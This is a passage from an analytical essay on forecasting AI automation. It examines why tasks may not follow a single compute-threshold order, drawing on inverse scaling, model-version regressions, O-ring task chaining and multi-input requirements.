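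Developers first *pre-train* a language model to predict text, then *post-train* it to adjust how it reasons and responds. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New ways of training models to reason then let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, the new methods reduce the cost of pre-training a model from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million. OpenAI probably applied these methods to a model smaller than GPT-4.5 because working at that scale would have taken too long and Anthropic was ahead in coding.

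GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at coding and search despite using less compute. This is compatible with ranking tasks by effective compute, which accounts for GPT-5's better algorithms. If GPT-5 used a third as much compute as GPT-4.5 but its new methods made that compute ten times as effective, its effective compute would be about 3.3 times as high.

However, Epoch AI notes that the saving depends on the benchmark. If it were tenfold for coding and only twofold for recalling facts, GPT-5 would be ahead of GPT-4.5 at coding and behind it at recalling facts. This is plausible, because Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends largely on its size. But Epoch AI doesn't describe a test on which GPT-4.5 beat GPT-5, so it isn't established that each model is better at some tasks.

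Compute may be an even weaker guide to performance when the models come from different developers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. The evidence is indirect, but Anthropic's emphasis on coding would explain the difference.

### Larger models that choose the wrong answer

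In 2022 and 2023, researchers looked for *inverse scaling*, where performance falls as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks that show it. The contest attracted 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes. The organisers tested models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. They included some models that contestants couldn't use, so that nobody could win by exploiting one model family's quirks. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

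The organisers suggest four reasons why larger models did worse:

- **Memorised text.** In one task, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelt word such as "prios". Larger models more often corrected the spelling.
- **Bad patterns in the training data.** People often make certain logical errors, and a model that predicts human text well may reproduce them.
- **An easier task that resembles the real one.** Asked to round a number to a certain number of significant figures, a model may choose the answer with that number of decimal places.
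- **Misleading examples.** The model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. In all the examples, good bets win and bad ones lose, but in the final question the outcome doesn't match the odds.

Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google then tried the same tasks on PaLM, which had about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), they found that as models grew, performance still fell on four of the eleven tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. They suggest, but did not test, that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, that medium-sized models can do the distracting task and give its answer, and that large models can tell the two apart.

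If this is right, much inverse scaling doesn't produce crossings. Suppose a small model guesses between two answers and gets 50%, while a medium-sized model usually chooses the wrong one and gets 20%. The medium-sized model scores lower, but the small one can't do the task either.

Repeating misspelt sentences is different, because small models usually did it correctly. Larger models were worse at it but better at predicting text, which makes this a crossing, at least with the contest's prompts. Even the largest version of PaLM did about as badly as the smallest, or worse. The task is also an exception to the claim that every task has a compute threshold.

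A small change to the prompt often brought out the missing ability. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example, none of the four remaining tasks showed a steady decline with size. On the task that tested a rule of logic, an example with its reasoning written out brought models of every size close to 100%. The declines therefore depend heavily on the prompt, and extending the original downward curves would have given wrong forecasts for most of the tasks.

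### Longer reasoning can lower accuracy

More inference compute can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. On similar questions with irrelevant code added, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning.

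The largest decline is less convincing. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model R1 was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. But the researchers hadn't set the length of R1's reasoning, which may have run longer in attempts that had already gone wrong. When they varied the requested amount of reasoning, R1's accuracy didn't show this decline. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined in both cases, so longer reasoning probably did cause some of its mistakes.

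When the researchers requested more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 did better at logic puzzles that involve combining many clues. So the same model does better with little reasoning on one task and with much reasoning on another. *GATE* can't represent this inversion because extra inference compute never makes a model worse in *GATE*.

It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use, because Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to find such failures. With longer reasoning, accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests and declined little on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The problem may also depend on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's accuracy collapsed as it reasoned for longer. After training that also rewarded the quality of its reasoning, its accuracy rose with longer reasoning,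 to a peak of about 77%.

### More answers and more mistakes

Post-training can change how readily a model answers when it is unsure, so some declines in performance are hard to interpret, including one in OpenAI's results. OpenAI tested its reasoning models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from public information. It measured how often each model was right and how often it *hallucinated*, or made something up. Willison (2025) reproduces the results on his blog.

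| Result on PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

The newer o3 was right more often than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a made-up answer 37% of the time, and o3 only 8%. Which model is better then depends on the cost of a mistake. If a correct answer earns one point and a hallucination costs *c* points, the average scores are

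o1: 0.47 − 0.16*c*

o3: 0.59 − 0.33*c*.

o3 scores higher if *c* is below about 0.7, and o1 scores higher above that. In a pub quiz, where a wrong answer costs nothing, o3 would be the better partner. A biographer who had to correct every false claim might prefer o1.

If answering questions and avoiding false claims count as separate tasks, o1 and o3 each do better than the other on one of them. The result supports little beyond that, because the figures come from one internal test that outsiders can't inspect, and they don't show whether post-training or some other difference between the models was responsible. Willison doubted that the result deserved its headlines.

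*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, found that questions easy for people were generally easy for language models too. But even the larger models, with more post-training, had no range of easy questions that they always answered correctly. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher commenting on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that these models tended to give plausible wrong answers where other models would have avoided the question. Zhou's team later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though they describe these examples as anecdotal.

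A larger model may give more wrong answers than a smaller one without having lost any ability, because the smaller model may have avoided those questions rather than solved them. A large model that solves a hard sum but fails an easy one isn't enough alone to show that the two tasks change order of difficulty between models.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 seemed to lose its ability to recognise prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the March version had correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes and the June version only 2.4%. These figures came from the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023).

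Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They argued that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so both were equally bad at the task.

Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version got 84.0% right and the June version got 51.1%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the March version was doing more than guessing, and Narayanan and Kapoor judged it too harshly.

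But the revised results also support their main point. The prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version wrote an average of 638 characters per answer, while the June version wrote about four, so it had largely stopped following the instruction. Without that instruction, even the March version got only 59.6%. Nobody had shown that the June version could no longer do the arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that its behaviour had changed and that slightly different prompts would bring out the ability.

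The June version did better than the March version on questions that require combining several facts, so with these prompts each version beat the other on some tasks. That might not be true with the best prompt for each version. A forecaster who wants to know what AI could do should use the best prompts, but a company whose software sent the same prompt every day would have noticed worse results on some tasks.

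Such changes can also make results hard to reproduce. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests how models apply rules with exceptions, reports that several scores for leading models could not be replicated six weeks later with the same prompt and harness.

### Faulty questions and luck

A wrong answer key can make a better model look worse. McKenzie and colleagues point out that swapping the labels in a set of simple true-or-false questions would almost certainly produce inverse scaling. Suppose the key is wrong for 100 of 1,000 such questions. A model that always answers correctly scores 900, and one that is right 95% of the time scores about 860. The totals rank the models correctly, but on the 100 faulty questions the weaker model gets about five marks and the stronger one gets none, so a question-by-question comparison would show about five false regressions.

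*Contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen test answers in training, can also make the better model score lower. Suppose an old model can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. A newer model that can solve 65% but has seen no answers scores three points lower.

Luck matters most when scores are close. If a model has a 60% chance of success on each of 500 questions, the standard error of its score is

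√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

If we treat the two models' scores as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of a single score, or about 3.1 points. If the old model scores 60% and the new one 57%, the decline is about one standard error. Two equally good models would produce a decline at least that large about one time in six. Reducing the standard error of the difference to one point would take 4,800 questions.

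Two models that answer the same questions usually find the same ones hard, so treating them as independent exaggerates the uncertainty. Only the questions on which their results differ matter. If *b* is the number that only the old model solves, *c* the number that only the new model solves and *n* the total, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

With *b* = 50, *c* = 35 and *n* = 500, the new model is again three points behind, but the standard error is only 1.8 points. This is stronger evidence of a real decline, though still not conclusive.

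### What a rising average can hide

A *negative flip* is a question that the old model solved and the new one fails. Negative flips can be common even when the average rises, for example when an old model solves 600 of 1,000 questions and its successor solves 650.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 520 | 80 |
| **Old model wrong** | 130 | 270 |

The average has risen by five points, yet there are 80 negative flips. The two scores alone are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 350. Researchers define the *negative flip rate* in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of questions, which gives 8% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the number of questions the old model got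 right, which gives 13.3%.

If the average stayed the same or rose despite even one negative flip, the new model must also have correctly answered at least one question that the old model missed. Those two questions form a crossing, provided the results aren't due to luck.

Sheng and Lu studied six pairs of openly available models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points in each pair, but every pair also had negative flips, which are questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Another question described a teacher with five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 correctly used a weekly total of 33 classes, but Qwen3's answer fits a total of 13, as if there were only one weekday. On one programming benchmark, the old models in five of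 the pairs solved between 43 and 125 problems, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of these.

Flips can be more common when the new model is only slightly better on average, as *MUSCLE* (2024) found in earlier model updates. A rough ranking of tasks could survive if flips affected only questions that the old model had barely managed. Sheng and Lu found that flips on multiple-choice questions were concentrated where the old model had been less confident, but on the programming problems its confidence predicted flips little better than chance.

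Sheng and Lu used one answer per question, which can't show how often a model would get a question right. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3. By Cacioli's criterion, Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254.

The criterion is lenient, because a change of two correct answers in ten was enough to meet it. But on at least half of these questions, the number of correct answers in ten changed by nine or more. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, a change that large would occur through luck on only about one question in 25,000.

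Cacioli also checked the finding by randomly shuffling which results belonged to the old model and which to the new. Shuffling often produced more than 254 declines, and 299 was within the normal range. This doesn't mean that the declines were luck, because the shuffling appears, from the numbers, to have swapped the results for whole questions. That would turn large gains into equally large declines, so about half of the 560 changed questions would decline in every shuffle.

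These are the clearest crossings between successive models, because many of the changes are too large to be luck. The crossings also extend to whole subjects. Qwen 3 got worse at more law questions than it got better at, but improved overall in physics, psychology and economics. Llama 3.1 got worse overall in physics but improved in law, psychology and economics. However, the models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a single exam question is much narrower than most paid tasks.

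### Successors and rivals in 2026

Comparisons published in 2026 include newer commercial models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. They used two prompts, worded the same for every model. One asks for the grade directly. The other asks the model to rate how well the passage answers a list of questions, and a rule turns the ratings into a grade. The table shows the share of grades that exactly matched those of human assessors on queries from 2019.

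| Comparison | Direct grade | Grade from questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, then GPT-5 mini | 55.8%, then 35.6% | 39.0%, then 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, then Qwen3.5-9B | 58.1%, then 36.1% | 47.9%, then 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, then Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0%, then 35.9% | 14.1%, then 31.1% |
| GPT-4o mini against Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.8% against 47.6% | 39.0% against 52.2% |

Llama improved with both prompts. Its early versions often failed to give valid ratings with the second prompt, so part of its gain with that prompt may come from better formatting. In each of the other three comparisons, one model did better with the first prompt and the other did better with the second. The same happened with queries from 2020, but GPT-5 mini's lead with the second prompt was only one point on those queries.

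These inversions are reliable, but they are between two ways of doing the same job, so they are weak evidence about different abilities. GPT-5 mini's direct grades matched the human grades far less often than GPT-4o mini's did, but their correlation with the human grades was only slightly lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.61. GPT-5 mini probably ranked the passages in a similar order but set the boundaries between grades differently. Yu and colleagues found that newer models sometimes interpreted the criteria too strictly, which a new prompt might correct.

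*AutoLab* (2026) compares new models with their predecessors on 36 long research and engineering tasks, using the same harness for each pair. Three of the four new models improved overall, but Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.09 lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus on a scale from 0 to 1. Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 Pro did better than its predecessor overall and at developing AI models, but worse at programming graphics chips. This mixed result is closer to the kind that matters to a forecaster, because someone might pay for either kind of work. But with only 36 tasks spread over several categories, a few lucky or unlucky attempts could account for it.

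Repeated runs may be especially important for newer models. *Two Truths and A Lie* (2026) tested how well models judge the quality of software requirements. Performance rose and fell from one generation to the next, and the false alarm rate also varied more from run to run for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

Ho and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models have opposite strengths, which is still the best evidence that the ranking of rival developers' leading models changes from task to task.

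Broad regressions seem to be unusual among leading models. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches automatically for questions that models get wrong, found that newer models had eliminated whole categories of earlier failures. GPT-5.2's remaining failures included a cluster on hyperfine splitting in EPR spectroscopy, a very specialised topic. But a model can eliminate most of its predecessor's failures in a subject and still get a few questions wrong that its predecessor answered correctly.

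## Tasks made of unlike subtasks

Most paid work combines subtasks that make quite different demands on AI. To organise a conference, for example, someone has to write invitations, compare the prices of venues and bargain with the owner of the best one. If AI can do the whole job only when it can do every part, the job's compute threshold is the highest threshold among its parts:

*θ*(job) = max(*θ*₁, *θ*₂, …, *θ*ₙ).

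Suppose the invitations need 10²³ FLOP of effective compute, the price comparison 10²⁴ and the bargaining 10²⁷, while translating a contract needs 10²⁵. Organizing the conference then has a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP and ranks after the translation, even though two of its three parts are easier. An employer could leave the bargaining to a person, or venues could publish fixed prices so that nobody needs to bargain. Either change would leave a smaller job with a threshold of 10²⁴, which ranks before the translation without any improvement in AI.

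The formula also assumes that combining the subtasks takes no extra ability. Mertens and colleagues suggest that AI may need additional training to combine short tasks into long ones. If so, combining them is another subtask, and it could have the highest threshold.

The shape of the automation function also depends on how finely a forecaster divides work. In the *GATE* example, AI can do 55% of tasks at 10³⁴ FLOP. If those tasks are small and each job needs ten of them chosen at random, AI can do 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, of jobs. When it can do 90% of the small tasks, it can do about 35% of the jobs. The curve for jobs therefore stays near zero for longer than the curve for tasks, then rises much more steeply.

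Coarse tasks can also hide crossings, where each of two models can do a task that the other can't. If one model can summarise news but not solve chemistry problems, and another can do the reverse, both fail at a job that needs both skills. The results of a test made up only of such jobs would fit a single ordering of tasks.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* deals with part of this problem by defining tasks as the lowest-level subtasks, so AI does either all of a task or none of it. But companies usually need a whole project completed, such as a conference, and dividing it between people and AI takes additional work.

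### Davidson's hundred tasks

Davidson gives the example of a presentation, which someone has to research, plan, write, check for errors and deliver. An AI system that can write a talk from a suitably formatted plan is useful only if someone produces a plan in that format. Producing the plan may take so much effort that companies don't bother until AI can do nearly everything.

He illustrates the consequences with a toy model:

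1. There are 100 low-level tasks, and AI becomes able to do them one at a time in random order.
2. Each high-level task needs 90 of the 100.
3. Companies can partly automate a high-level task only once AI can do 80 of its 90 low-level tasks.

The average timing follows from a simple formula. If a high-level task needs *m* of *N* low-level tasks, those *m* tasks divide the random order into *m* + 1 stretches of equal average length. The *k*th of them therefore arrives, on average, at step

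*k* × (*N* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

With Davidson's numbers, the 80th arrives at step 80 × 101 / 91, or about 89, and the 90th at step 90 × 101 / 91, or about 99.9. For most of the process, companies can't automate any high-level task even partly. Then, within a few steps, they become able to partly automate nearly all of them, and full automation follows about 11 steps later. After step 99, there is only one low-level task AI can't do, but nine out of ten high-level tasks need it, so AI becomes able to finish those 90% at the last step.

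Changing the assumptions shows which of them matter. The last two columns give the average timing as a share of all the steps.

| Low-level tasks in total | Needed for each high-level task | Needed before partial automation | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 80 | 88% | 99% |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 83% | 92% |

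Lowering the requirement for partial automation from 80 tasks to 45 moves it from step 89 to step 50 but doesn't affect full automation. Full automation comes late mainly because each high-level task needs many low-level tasks. The timing hardly changes in the third row, where two high-level tasks share only about eight low-level tasks on average, even though Davidson emphasises this overlap. When each high-level task needs only ten low-level tasks, full automation is more spread out, with AI able to do about a tenth of the high-level tasks by step 80 and a third by step 90.

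Overlap matters more if AI doesn't learn the tasks in random order. Suppose it learned everything that involves language before anything that involves handling objects. If each job needed 90 of 1,000 low-level tasks, AI could do a purely verbal job after learning as few as 90 tasks, or 9% of the total. In Davidson's version, where each job needs 90 of 100 tasks, AI must learn at least 90% of the tasks before it can do any job, whatever the order.

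Some evidence suggests that different kinds of work need similar abilities. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important various cognitive abilities were for their work, and found that the activities "converged on a shared cognitive core". This supports the toy model less than it seems to, because the researchers deliberately chose general abilities, such as memory, and left out the specialist skills that distinguish one worker from another. The employees also rated how much each ability mattered, not what level of it their work required, so a surgeon and a receptionist may both rate memory as important but need very different amounts of it.

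Davidson uses the toy model as a reason to expect a smaller FLOP gap, but the model measures progress in steps rather than compute. On the *GATE* curve from earlier, going from 89% to 100% of tasks takes about half an order of magnitude more compute. With the infinite tail, in which each order of magnitude automates a quarter of the remaining tasks, just going from 89% to 99% takes more than eight orders of magnitude. High-level tasks that are close together in the toy model could therefore be decades apart if the last few low-level tasks are hard enough.

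### Ten steps at 95%

The highest-subtask rule treats each part of a job as something that AI either can or can't do. With success rates, a job can be harder than any of its parts. If a job has ten steps, each succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of the time. A job with a hundred such steps succeeds about 0.6% of the time. To finish the ten-step job 95% of the time, AI must succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. So AI can pass every step at a 95% pass mark and still fail the job at the same mark.

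Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after a 1993 model by Michael Kremer. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, describes it as a chain that fails if any one step fails. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the aleximas newsletter, gives as examples a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

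When a job succeeds only if every step does, a small improvement in each step can greatly raise the job's success rate. If steps fail independently, raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% raises that of a ten-step job from 60% to 90%, and that of a hundred-step job from 0.6% to 37%.

But failures often aren't independent. A model may misinterpret its instructions in one attempt and get every step wrong, then get every step right in the next. If all the failures fell in the same 5% of attempts, the ten-step job would succeed 95% of the time.

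The calculation also fails when someone can catch and correct errors. Suppose a check notices 80% of failed steps, never rejects a good one, and gives AI one more try with the same 95% chance. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988,

and the ten-step job succeeds about 89% of the time instead of 60%. This works well for a program with good tests, because a failed test points to the mistake and the programmer can undo it. It works badly for an e-mail that offers a customer the wrong price, because the customer may accept before anyone notices.

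Evidence from office work doesn't fit the simplest version of compounding. If a task's chances to fail grew in proportion to its length, a model that succeeded at 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of ten-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues found a drop only to about 53%. One of the formulas they use is

*p* = exp(−*C* × *T*^*κ*),

where *T* is the time a person needs, *C* sets the overall difficulty and *κ* determines how quickly chances to fail build up with length. If *κ* is 1, they grow in proportion to length. Matching the drop from 60% to 53% requires a *κ* of about 0.09, so a task ten times as long behaves as if it had only about 1.2 times as many chances to fail.

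The success curve for long office tasks may be flat because these tasks have few critical steps, where a mistake would ruin the result. It could also be flat because success varies a lot for reasons the researchers' main model leaves out. In that model, the slope depends on how fast the number of critical steps grows with task length, divided by the amount of unexplained variation. The survey results fit both explanations, so long office tasks could still contain many critical steps.

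### What workers accept

The survey is also the broadest evidence on how AI's success varies between occupations. Mertens and colleagues collected 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples of text-based work, from workers who didn't know that AI had written the answers. The share of answers they found acceptable without changes ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair.

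Repair work came out highest, but the survey covered only tasks, or parts of tasks, that a model could complete in writing, so the result is very weak evidence about when AI will replace repairers. A model may write an excellent report on a broken boiler, but someone still has to mend the boiler. Under the highest-subtask rule, boiler repair ranks late because of the manual work, however early its paperwork ranks.

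The required quality matters more than the occupation. Raters judged 60% of the answers acceptable, but only 49.7% matched an average worker and 27% were better than that. The estimated time horizons also depend heavily on the required success rate. In mid-2024, the best models could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 60% success. At 80% success, the tasks were still no longer than about five minutes in late 2025. This seriously limits the models in jobs where many tasks must all go right.

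Mertens and colleagues distinguish two ways automation could advance. In a *crashing wave*, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a *rising tide*, it improves gradually at many tasks at once. Their results look like a rising tide. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%. Success rates on short and long tasks rose by similar amounts.

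METR's steep curve for software looks more like a crashing wave. Mertens and colleagues calculate that errors in workers' time estimates could explain the difference only if a typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5. Very short tasks don't seem to explain it either, since removing them from METR's data hardly changes the slope. The researchers think the kind of work probably matters more, because software tasks tend to have definite right answers.

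The survey also suggests that a model's size and its recency affect performance differently. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, but models with more than 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones mostly on short tasks. This is further evidence that a single measure of effective compute is incomplete.

Even if AI improves gradually at individual tasks, its ability to do whole jobs can rise fairly abruptly. Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent progress continues, the best models will succeed at most text tasks in their data 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound. The table shows what these rates would mean for a job of ten tasks if all ten must succeed without human correction and failures are independent.

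| Success on each task | Success on the ten-task job |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 88% | 28% |
| 97% | 74% |

The first ten-point gain in task success raises the job's success rate by about two points, while the nine-point gain from 88% to 97% raises it by 46 points. People would correct some of the mistakes, so real jobs would probably change more gradually.

But real jobs contain difficulties that the survey leaves out. Each example supplied all the necessary information in about 150 words, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. They never had to find the right file, ask a colleague what a request meant or continue from someone else's unfinished work. Success on the separate parts of a job may therefore overstate how well AI would do the whole job.

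### Why neighbouring steps matter

A company that uses AI for one step usually has to pay someone to check the result. It may save money by letting AI do several steps in a row and checking only the final result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the three middle steps as one *chain*, and the data scientist would check only the draft.

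Suppose a person can do the analysis in 35 minutes, and checking AI's work takes 30 minutes whether it covers one step or two. AI succeeds at the analysis 80% of the time and at the draft 90% of the time. If a check finds a failure, AI repeats the work and the person checks it again. The example counts only the person's time.

| Arrangement | Average time the person spends |
|---|---|
| Person analyses, AI drafts | 35 + 30 / 0.9 ≈ 68 minutes |
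| AI does both, with a check after each | 30 / 0.8 + 30 / 0.9 ≈ 71 minutes |
| AI does both, with one check at the end | 30 / (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 42 minutes |

The company should give both steps to AI, because that saves a whole round of checking. If the analysis were the only step to assign, the person should do it, because giving it to a person would take 35 minutes, while checking AI's analysis would take 37.5.

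The success rate AI needs for the analysis depends on who does the next step. AI's analysis is worth using on its own only if it succeeds more than about 86% of the time, but 49% is enough when AI does the analysis and the draft as a chain. A ranking by date of automation could therefore put the same analysis in very different places at two companies that use the same model.

The order of the steps also affects how much time a person spends. Suppose AI can do three steps, each with 95% success. If they come one after another, one check is enough, and the person spends about 35 minutes on average. If steps that only people can do come between them, the person has to check three times, which takes about 95 minutes. Demirer and colleagues call the second workflow more *fragmented*, although AI can do the same share of steps in both.

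They tested these ideas on tasks from the US occupational database O\*NET. Human assessments showed which tasks AI could help with, and Anthropic's Economic Index, which records how people use Claude, showed which tasks AI was actually doing. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model put them in order. They also used a second collection of business processes, which practitioners had documented in sequence. They found that:

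- The steps AI did were next to each other far more often than chance would produce.
- AI was more likely to do a step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps, even when the researchers compared similar steps in different workflows.
- Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, the more fragmented ones used AI for fewer steps.

This is good evidence that neighbouring steps affect where people use AI. Comparing similar steps in different workflows makes it less likely that the pattern arises just because some steps are easier for AI. But the workflows may differ in other ways. A company with well-organised digital records might find AI useful for several neighbouring steps even if it checked each one. The pattern also shows only where people use AI, and AI may be able to do many steps that nobody has yet asked it to do.

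Davidson recognises a related problem with fixed thresholds. When a company automates one task, it often standardises the work around it, which makes neighbouring tasks easier for AI. He suggests that the compute needed to do 30% of tasks might fall once AI has been able to do 20% for a few years. He expects that including this effect would make both very fast and very slow transitions somewhat less likely. He leaves it out because it would complicate his model, and because his other estimates are much more uncertain.

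### When automating one task makes another harder to automate

Automation can also raise the standard that AI has to meet on the remaining tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) considers a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks, where output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

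Suppose a job has two tasks, the worker's quality on each equals the share of time spent on it, and the job's output is the product of the two qualities. A worker who divides the time equally produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does the first task with a quality of 0.3, the worker can spend all the time on the second, and the output rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The machine is worth using even though it does the first task worse than the worker did.

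If we ignore what machines and workers cost, a machine initially needs a quality above 0.25 to be worth using on either task. Once it has taken over the first task, it would need a quality above 1 to improve on the worker at the second, even though the second task hasn't changed.

In the example from Demirer and colleagues' model, using AI for the draft lowered the success rate that AI needed for the analysis. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, using a machine for one task raises the standard a machine must meet on the other. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the job. Long routine workflows with costly checks should favour chains, while a surgeon freed from paperwork might become much harder to replace in the operating theatre. In both models, the level of ability at which automating a task becomes worthwhile depends on how the job's other tasks are done.

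It might still be possible to rank tasks in a single order by what AI *could* do, since a model's ability to analyse data stays the same when someone else drafts the report. But Davidson's thresholds also require automation to be profitable. Profitability depends on checks, neighbouring tasks and the worker's other duties, so the thresholds can move even when AI doesn't change.

### Broad progress and sudden reorganisation

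Companies can reorganise work suddenly even when AI improves smoothly. In the data scientist example, if AI's success rate at the analysis rose from 20% to 45%, a person would still do it. Just above 49%, the company would hand the whole analysis to AI. Demirer and colleagues expect many such switches as AI becomes reliable enough for longer chains. Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may have to automate several tasks together for automation to pay. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that AI then changes how companies divide work into tasks, as well as who does each one.

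The survey evidence for broad, gradual progress on separate text tasks is fairly strong. The case for sudden changes in whole jobs is weaker, because it rests mostly on economic models. Demirer and colleagues found that AI use clusters within workflows, but they didn't follow companies over time to see whether it arrives in bursts. Even if each company reorganises suddenly, different companies will do so at different times, so total use of AI could still grow smoothly.

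## Tasks that need several inputs at once

Even a task that can't usefully be divided into steps may need several inputs at once. To load a dishwasher, a robot needs a trained model, enough computing power to run the model in real time, recordings of people handling dishes, and a hand or other gripper. A robot without a gripper can't do the task, even if its developer has a thousand times the training compute needed.

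We can describe such a task by replacing its single threshold with a list:

- the training compute for the model, adjusted for better algorithms
- the inference compute for each attempt
- the amount of relevant data
- the sensors or body

AI can do the task only if it has enough of everything on the list. Forecasting models use shorter lists. *GATE* leaves out the availability and quality of data. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* leaves out the body because it considers only cognitive tasks, which it defines as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. By this definition, a plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak and deciding second by second what to do about it, but not turning the wrench.

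### Two tasks and two inputs

Suppose that only training compute and data matter, and that we measure both in powers of ten. Task A needs 10²⁶ FLOP and 10³ hours of recordings, which we can write as (26, 3). Task B needs 10²⁸ FLOP but only 10 hours of recordings, or (28, 1).

| Developer's compute and data | Task A (26, 3) | Task B (28, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (26, 1) | no | no |
| (28, 1) | no | yes |
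| (26, 3) | yes | no |
| (28, 3) | yes | yes |

A developer who starts at (26, 1) can do neither task. B becomes possible first if compute grows first, and A does if data grow first. The two middle rows form a crossing, which is not due to luck or faulty tests.

In this scheme, one task comes before another if it needs no more of any input and less of at least one. This gives a partial order, in which A and B are not ranked against each other. A third task that needs (29, 4) still comes after both, no matter how the inputs grow.

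We can rank one task above another only if it needs more of every input, so each added input leaves fewer pairs of tasks we can rank. If the requirements were unrelated, we could rank two randomly chosen tasks half the time with two inputs, a quarter of the time with three and an eighth of the time with four. Real requirements are probably related, since hard tasks tend to need more of everything, and that would let us rank more pairs. But "data" is really many inputs, because recordings of people loading dishwashers won't help much with tax forms, and counting them separately would let us rank fewer.

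### When a single order returns

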